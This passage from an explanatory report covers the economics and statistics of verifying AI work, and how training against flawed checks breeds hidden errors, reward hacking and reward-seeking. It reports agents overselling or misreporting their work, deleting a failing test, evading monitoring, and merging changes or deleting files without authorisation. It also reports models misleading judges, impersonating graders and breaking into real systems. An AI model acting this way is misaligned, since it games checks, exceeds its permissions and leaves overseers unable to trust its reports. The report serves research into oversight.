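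*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict mathematically. In the model, a worker chooses how likely they are to hand a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task. Depending on the worker's abilities, the best choice is to do everything themselves, hand everything over unchecked, or hand everything over and check it.

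The model predicts abrupt switches between these ways of working. A worker who is only slightly better than a colleague at catching errors may delegate everything while the colleague delegates nothing. This happens because the model assumes that the worker's payoff changes linearly with the probability of delegating, which makes all or nothing the best choice. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises faster the more the worker delegates, the switch becomes gradual.

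In the main model, as workers become less able to catch errors, the effort they put into checking delegated work falls smoothly to zero rather than dropping suddenly. A sudden drop could occur if a little checking caught almost nothing and a lot caught most errors, but the model rules this out by assuming that checking has diminishing returns. That assumption may be poor for tasks that look easy to check, where a quick look can catch very little.

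The conflict between worker and institution depends on a different assumption, that success matters more to the institution, relative to the cost of effort, than to the worker. In the paper's main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Preventing a failure is therefore worth about six times as much effort to the institution as to the worker, ignoring the cost of redoing the task. Access to AI can make even a rational, well-informed worker less valuable to the institution, but only if their interests differ. A better AI can make this problem worse by leading people who are bad at checking to delegate.

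The main model assumes that workers know how reliable the AI is. In an extension, workers who overestimate its reliability delegate too much. Workers who overestimate their own ability to catch errors should also delegate too much, since delegation is more attractive in the model to workers who are better at catching them.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data from a clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 44.7% of 38 cases entirely right, the AI alone got 36.8%, and the two together got 39.5%. From this they estimate that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, even though, under the model, about 90% of the time spent on the assisted cases went to checking. But the estimate depends on a difference of one case, because the two together got 15 right and the AI alone got 14. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

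### Cheap production and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI will make producing work much cheaper without making it much cheaper to verify. Their simplified model has two costs for each task:

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, and *K* is computing power combined with reusable knowledge. In the second formula, *w* is the wage, *t* is how long it takes to learn from the outcome whether the work was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. The delay *t* may be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for an investment in a start-up.

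As *K* grows, the cost of automating any task falls towards zero, while the cost of verifying it stays the same. More tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms have an incentive to use AI for them anyway. Verification may even get more expensive, because people gain experience partly by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Catalini and colleagues think deliberate practice could prevent this.

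The main result follows almost directly from leaving *K* out of the second formula. Computers have made some checking much easier, as with machine-checked proofs. Catalini and colleagues deal with such cases partly by defining any check that a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as production instead of verification. They also assume that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems have the same blind spots. That is a real danger, but the model can't show how serious it is, because the danger is one of its assumptions.

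The model also assumes that the wage and the most anyone will pay to verify a task stay fixed, and that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output. If AI improved until only 0.1% of the invoices in the earlier example were wrong, a perfect check would be worth only $1 per invoice. Nearly all unchecked invoices would be correct, and paying $30 to check each one would be a waste. Whether a growing amount of unverified work is a growing problem therefore depends on how fast error rates fall compared with how fast the amount of work and the cost of each error rise.

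In science, AI may already have widened the gap between the effort of writing a paper and the effort of checking one. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work. AI has weakened that filter, while every reader still has to reconstruct the argument to check it. In October 2025, the computer science section of a major preprint site began accepting survey articles only if they had passed peer review. Ma proposes that authors publish a map of their claims, evidence and assumptions alongside each paper. They would make the map once, and it would save time for everyone who later checks the paper.

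### When all firms buy more verification

A check that is profitable for one firm may be less profitable when every firm adopts it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. For example, an agent might use that capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software its owner wanted. Diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Firms can pay for verification, which here means reducing the agents' incentive to divert capacity rather than catching faulty work afterwards.

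Pinter finds that more verification by all firms does not necessarily make people better off if the amount of AI capacity stays the same. When more AI capacity does useful work, firms want more workers and wages rise, which makes additional useful AI work less profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, their incentive to divert capacity rises again, offsetting some of the benefit. But people can be better off if firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification.

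The offsetting effect depends on a fixed supply of labour and on AI and workers complementing each other in production. The effect would be weaker if firms could easily hire more people without raising wages. It also requires agents that give some weight to the firm's profit, because an agent that optimised only its evaluation score would not respond to wages.

### Choosing which outputs get a full check

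A company can also use a quick check to decide which outputs to check fully. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the quick check scores each output from 0 to 1, the best policy has two thresholds. The company rejects outputs that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one, and fully checks those in between.

This result depends on the scores being calibrated, so that 80% of outputs with a score of 0.8 are right. Suppose a full check costs $30 and always gives the right verdict, accepting a wrong output costs $1,000, and rejecting a right one costs $100. The company should then accept an output without a full check only if its score is above 0.97, because below that the expected loss from accepting it exceeds $30. By the same reasoning, it should reject anything below 0.3 without a check.

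But relying on a score is dangerous when very high or low scores are wrong. If a tenth of the outputs that score 0.99 are wrong, the company will accept them all and lose an average of $100 on each. It will never discover this by fully checking only the doubtful outputs. Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed another method that doesn't assume the scores are calibrated. It also sends a small random share of the high- and low-scoring outputs for a full check, and adjusts the thresholds based on the results.

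### Auditing accepted work

The most direct way to find out what a check misses is to fully check a random sample of the work it accepted. In the invoice example, the quick check accepts 985 of every 1,000 invoices, including 35 that are wrong. Suppose the company fully checks 200 of the accepted invoices and finds 7 errors, or 3.5%. It can then estimate that there are about 34 errors among all 985. The quick check caught 15 errors, so it missed about 34 out of 49, or around 70%.

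This audit costs $6,000. If the company does it before sending the invoices out, the audit catches 7 errors that would have cost $7,000, so it pays for itself even if the company never switches to a better check.

Audits are harder to interpret when they find nothing. The formula for random software tests applies here too: if a share *p* of the accepted work is wrong, an audit of *n* items finds no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit. For small values of *p*, the answer is close to

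*p* = 3/*n*

So if an audit of *n* items finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*:

| To show that the rate is below | Full checks needed, with no errors found | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | $1,800 |
| 1% | 300 | $9,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $90,000 |

Finding even one error in 300 items raises the bound on the true error rate to 1.6%. The rule also requires that the sample be random and the full check be complete. It bounds the share of accepted work that is wrong, not the miss rate, so a check that caught nothing could pass such an audit if the AI rarely made mistakes.

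Audits therefore take more work as AI improves, because errors become harder to find. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves a stronger result for a related problem, testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When the model's error rate halves, measuring this match precisely enough to be useful takes roughly four times as many examples. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a good answer without correct labels for some examples, so another AI model's judgments are not a substitute for those labels.

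### Planting errors

If one output in a thousand is wrong, a tester who wants to try a check on 30 real errors has to fully review about 30,000 outputs to find them. Planting 30 known errors takes much less effort. The tester mixes them into ordinary work, counts how many the check accepts, and removes them all afterwards.

Tests with few planted errors still give only rough estimates. If a check accepts 12 of 40 planted errors, its estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so a check that catches all 30 errors planted in a test could still miss nearly 10% of errors of that kind. Relying on errors that happen to appear in a random sample gives even rougher estimates. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a random sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one lowers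 the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with more defects gives a steadier estimate, but using it to predict results on ordinary work requires weighting each type of item by how common it is in that work.

Testing a check with planted errors gives a misleading catch rate if the planted errors differ from real ones. Suppose someone tests a check on summaries by planting contradictions, and it catches 90% of them. If 80% of real errors are omissions, of which the check catches 20%, and the rest are contradictions, it catches only 34% of real errors. A company could come to believe in a 90% catch rate this way. People can plant only the kinds of error they think of, which are likely to be the kinds they already look for.

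The checker may also read more carefully than usual during the test, either because they know about the planted errors or because they have just caught several in a row. The test would then overestimate how well they normally check. Planting only a few errors at a time, over several weeks, should reduce this problem.

Planted errors do not show how often a check rejects good work. To measure that, the tester needs outputs that are known to be right. METR, for example, had maintainers review human-written patches that projects had already merged. It also helps to run a small audit alongside the planted errors. If the audit turns up a kind of real error that nobody planted, the tester can plant that kind next time.

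## Training models against checks that miss errors

When developers use a check to train a model, the check's mistakes affect what the model produces afterwards. A poor check used only to review invoices lets errors through, but it doesn't change the AI that prepares the invoices.

Most large language models now go through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces many outputs, a check scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the check may be a test suite. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people rate a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model to imitate those ratings because training needs far more scores than people could give. With either kind of check, a wrong output that gets a high score receives the same reinforcement as a right one. According to Wei's verifier's law, AI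 learns most easily where checking is easy, but it learns to pass the check, which can differ from doing the task correctly.

### How the miss rate grows

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a hidden one. The check accepts 90% of the right answers, 20% of those with obvious errors and all of those with hidden errors. In each round of training, the developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to reproduce their mix of the three kinds.

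| Rounds of training | Right | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Accepted by the check | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 77% | 9% | 14% | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 2% | 17% | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 42% | 0% | 58% | 96% | 100% |

The check never changes. After 20 rounds, it would still catch 80% of obvious errors, but the model no longer makes any. The miss rate rises because training removes the errors the check can catch and leaves the others.

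The model's error rate falls from 40% to 19% over the first two rounds, then rises above 50%. The share of answers that the check accepts increases throughout, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the model was steadily improving.

In each round, the share of any kind of answer changes by the factor

acceptance rate for that kind / average acceptance rate

The check accepts 90% of right answers, so they become more common while the average acceptance rate is below 90% and less common once it is above. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes training as re-weighting a population of outputs. It shows that the average level of a trait then follows the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution.

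The late decline happens only because hidden errors score better than right answers. If the check accepted every right answer, hidden errors would level off at 14%, and training would be a clear gain overall, although the check would miss every remaining error. But checks often score some wrong outputs above right ones. A reader may prefer a confident wrong answer to a right one that admits doubt, and strict tests can reject good code. Real training can also lead a model to kinds of output that it hardly ever produced before. On a task that the model can't yet do, a wrong answer that passes the check may be much easier to find than a right one.

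### Judges who did worse after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first direct demonstration with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared outputs from two small language models before and after reinforcement learning, and judges did not know which version had produced each output.

In the first task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a competition problem. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The team already knew which outputs were right because several people had answered the reading questions without a time limit,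 and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on this kind of argument, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. The table gives the judges' error rate (the share of all their verdicts that were wrong) and their miss rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

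| Task and reward | Judges' error rate | Judges' miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. With the task-specific reward, the judges were less accurate than random guessing.

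The judges made at least as much effort after the model's training as before it. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's outputs had changed in ways that made the judges' usual methods fail. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made its error easy to find.

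Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a much better reward. The question-answering model got credit only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all of the benchmark's tests. Both became more accurate, and the judges' miss rate rose far less than before. On the reading questions, judges more often said they were unsure, because this training had not made the arguments more persuasive. So most of the harm seems to have come from flaws in the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. But developers can't simply switch to the better reward, because they use ratings mainly for tasks where they have no list of right answers.

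The experiment has important limitations. In the programming task, the model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, without any human ratings. The team chose this reward because judges in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward predicted judges' verdicts almost as well as one judge's verdicts predicted another's, but it is a simulation of RLHF. For the reading task, the paper lists the model's training input as the question and the two answers, without the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and arguing better was the main way to raise its score. The judges could hardly have read the passage either, since most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words).

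The models were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, so its score would depend less on persuading anyone. On questions it still got wrong, though, it might well be more persuasive.

### Penalising the errors that someone notices

A developer who discovers the hidden errors can add a second check, often called a monitor, and penalise the model for whatever it flags. If a monitor caught half of the hidden errors in the example above from the start, the errors it missed would still make up 41% of the model's answers after 20 rounds, compared with 58% without a monitor.

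Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that detects *reward hacking* at the start of training may stop detecting it later. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. They cite studies in which models trained against AI judges learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to catch, or to impersonate the judge.

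Their alternative is to let the model learn to cheat in a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. When the monitor flags an output, the training update goes into this set. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor could not detect, presumably because the model had learned both kinds of cheating in the same parameters. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

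### When models act on what they think the grader rewards

In the numerical example, hidden errors spread without the model learning that a check exists. A capable model may also learn to predict what the *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. Researchers call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on those predictions.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that does what its developers want behaves in the same way as long as the grader rewards what they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by giving models false beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users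 who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If *f* is a style of code, the measure is

rate of *f* when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate of *f* when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The reversal matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume users shared it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also work poorly, because capable models sometimes recognise this as a test. To validate the method, the team applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

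They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. One test went beyond style. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise:

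| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed honesty scored well, and testing it under those conditions would have reassured a developer.

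Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. So a model that learns to exploit one kind of check may become more responsive to graders in general.

These results concern unfinished models and mostly coding tasks, and the effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find it when repeating the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training against automatic checks. This was a project for a short course and covered one model. Olmo 3 probably also had much less of this training than o3, so both results could be correct.

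Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward helps on almost any task. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task, each with a different loophole. The model can use any one loophole in only 1% of its training, but it can practise guessing what the grader will reward in all of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops this kind of argument mathematically. It gives a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

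More varied training is a standard remedy when a model has learned a narrow trick. It may remove the trick but strengthen the model's habit of looking for what the grader rewards. It also can't penalise a model that predicts the grader correctly every time, since that model gets full marks.

### Work that looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar problems in everyday use. It is based mainly on his experience with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

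He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this. It usually skipped the trickier parts, where an omission was hard to notice. Its reports tended to include long lists of completed steps, sometimes with tick marks. On very difficult, long, unsupervised tasks, models quite often cheated without making this clear. Separate AI reviewers helped but were sometimes misled by the write-ups.

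Most of this happened on large or difficult tasks, especially those a program could not easily check. Greenblatt thinks people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see much less of it. He had not seen these models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. When he asked a model whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't.

His explanation is more speculative. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded outputs that looked complete, and that models learned habits that make work appear successful. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't think the models have a coherent plan to deceive anyone.

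Some of what he saw may have other causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before reaching its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once, so training may have taught it to avoid hitting that limit. That would not explain why it did not report that the work was incomplete. His evidence is also one expert's impression of two models, without counts or a controlled comparison, and he says his use of them is unusual. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding tool Codex oversold its work less but was also less capable on tasks that are hard to specify or check.

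Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone by then. The forecast covers tasks that are as hard for the later models as his tasks were for the models he used. He expects companies to fix the versions of the problem that customers can easily notice and measure, but he thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work where experts disagree and a quick human check achieves little.

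### How often current models cheat

The models have changed a great deal since April. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts it as cheating if an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

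The results vary enormously. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic's models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
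| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning evidently does not always lead to frequent cheating, since the models at the top of the table also had a lot of this training. Even models from the same company differ widely in how often they cheat.

The low rates fit Greenblatt's forecast, but they don't confirm it. He was mostly describing long projects whose quality is hard to judge, whereas a benchmark can count only the cheating its designers know how to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by building loopholes into the tasks so that a program can tell when an agent has used one. As with planted errors, though, the program can't catch agents using loopholes nobody planted.

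A low rate would also mean less if developers had trained their models against similar tests, since training can remove the detectable forms of cheating and leave others. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between grader and user as a test and therefore choosing the user's preferred style.

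Other evaluators have reported more cheating, though with earlier models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. The models Greenblatt used disclosed unfinished work more readily. Højmark and colleagues report that METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A later model in that line, GPT-6.2 Sol, has one of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have largely fixed the problem within months, or the two tests may measure different things.

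### Lack of skill or a lesson from training

A simpler explanation for many of these failures is that the models weren't good enough at the task. People catch a model's obvious errors first, so the ones that remain will look misleading even if nothing in training favoured them. Greenblatt accepts that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to a lack of ability.

If failures on a given task come from a lack of skill, they should fade as models improve. If they come from training, they may persist or get worse, because a more capable model can find more of the errors that a check misses.

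The best way to tell them apart is to keep the model's ability the same and change something else. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the same starting models became more accurate when the reward was better, so lack of skill can't fully explain why they failed to improve under the flawed reward. Højmark and colleagues' experiment is even clearer. The late version of o3 could keep its promise, because it did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

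In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could see. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests was good enough, 33% cheated before seeing any work by others. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Both groups were equally able to do the task honestly, although the teammate's work also showed the second group how to cheat. In another experiment, only the label on the cheat differed. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. An agent concerned only with its score should have avoided the rejected cheat, so much of the cheating looks like imitation.

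A model may also mislead people without anything like a motive. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs. Their model may have had no internal signs of deception, as one would expect if training had simply made convincing errors more common, or the method may not have been sensitive enough to detect them.

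Greenblatt's examples lack a controlled comparison, but researchers could run one by giving a model the same long project twice, telling it once that an expert will examine every part and once that a quick automatic grader will score it. If the work is clearly better when the model expects the expert, a lack of skill does not explain the worse version. If there is no difference, the model may lack the skill or may not have believed what it was told, and invented documents like those in Højmark and colleagues' study could help rule out disbelief. A simpler test is to ask separately for a part that the model skipped. If the model does it correctly, it had the skill to do that part, though it may still have struggled to keep track of the whole project.

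## Oversight schemes that assume checking is cheap

An *oversight scheme* is an arrangement in which people or trusted systems judge an AI's work to correct or approve the work or to train the AI. Companies, lawmakers and researchers rely on five main kinds. Fully checking every output would often take as long as doing the work, so each scheme depends on how many errors a quicker check can catch.

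### A person approves each output

In the simplest scheme, an AI prepares the work and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Clinicians sign AI-drafted notes this way, and many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. The scheme assumes that a person can judge each item in the time available. A reviewer who spends one minute on each request can check 480 in an eight-hour day, and a team of agents can easily make more than that.

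The EU's AI Act relies on a looser version of the scheme. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve every output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions in areas such as policing and border control.

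These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The rules will apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and still not know how many wrong outputs the staff approve. Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot carry out the oversight these policies require. He worries that such policies make faulty systems look acceptable, and wants agencies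 to show that human oversight works before they adopt a system that depends on it.

Reviewers can let errors through, as the physicians did who sent faulty AI drafts to patients unedited. People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target among other objects, much as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If reviewing AI work is similar, people will get worse at it as the AI improves. Fewer errors would still get through in total, because there would be far fewer to miss, but a reviewer's miss rate on a poor AI would underestimate their miss rate on a good one.

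Approval also fails if an agent bypasses it or misreports its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents severely oversold their success in around 2% of them and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Some merged changes without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary listed the tests as converted, so someone who read only the summary would have approved the work.

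Defenders of human approval reply that systems should ask people less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warns that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue". The company ran its coding tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the tool can reach, and found that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A person with the same total time could then spend about six times as long on each request.

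They also argue that approval makes someone responsible for the outcome and gives them the power to stop the system. That is a good argument when failures are visible and people can reverse them. But when an error is hidden, the person who gave approval may be blamed for something they had no realistic chance of finding.

### People rate outputs for training

In RLHF, a rater may spend only minutes on an answer, and the ratings then shape millions of later answers that no rater sees. Not every rating has to be right. If raters choose the worse of two answers a third of the time at random, the better answer still wins twice as often, and training favours it. But the scheme assumes that raters' mistakes have no pattern. If they always miss the same third of errors, training teaches the model that those errors are acceptable.

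Raters' mistakes have patterns. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with a more assertive tone. The question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained on ratings became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Results from OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the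 model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

This failure became public quickly because millions of people could recognise flattery. A model that learned to hide gaps in a long technical report could keep its high ratings much longer.

RLHF has strengths, however. If a user wants a friendlier email or a clearer explanation, their opinion is almost a full check. Developers can also hire specialists for hard subjects and use automatic tests where right answers exist. But even supporters of RLHF expect it to become inadequate at some point, because AI can take on harder tasks each year while people's ability to judge them stays about the same. Critic models are one attempt to close that gap.

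### Critic models

A critic model is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output, so that a person only has to decide whether each reported fault is real. Jan Leike (2023) argued for this approach in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave as head of alignment at OpenAI. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a critic names an input that triggers a bug and the line of code responsible, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly easily.

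Leike sees this as an example of a general principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and people can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. He accepts some exceptions, such as encryption, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Wentworth would presumably compare the smartphone to his air conditioner. A buyer can tell which phone they like, but a critic would have to tell them about a flaw they had never thought to look for.

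Leike also proposed testing whether critics help by planting errors and comparing how often judges find them with a critic's help and how often other judges find them alone. An audience member objected that judges or their critics might recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw. Leike agreed that avoiding this could be difficult.

OpenAI had already tried this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues showed people criticisms written by a model. The criticisms helped people find more flaws in AI summaries, human summaries, and deliberately misleading human summaries. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that the models could detect some flaws that their criticisms left out, so a lack of criticism was weak evidence that a summary was sound.

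Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Its critic model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. But the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

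Research papers were much harder to check. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the faults it reported matched a known error. A person using it would have had to examine about 15 other reports for every known error it found, though some of those reports may have described real errors that nobody had recorded. Models are also far more capable now, so these figures are a poor guide to how many errors a current critic would find in the same papers.

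Critics in 2026 still show the same trade-off on some tasks. The AI checker that found omissions in clinical notes also flagged many notes with no known omission, and some of the model-written tests in SWE-ABS were at first so strict that they rejected good code.

A critic may also fail to look where the problem is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests that its models had been told were simulations. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic used an AI-run search to find the relevant records, scanned about 141,000 of them, and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of records, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident.

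Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search is much stronger evidence than the earlier one, but finding four incidents that the company already knew about is a limited test of how often the search misses incidents. The initial scan could still have missed an unknown incident that left different traces.

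### Reviewers who believe the write-up

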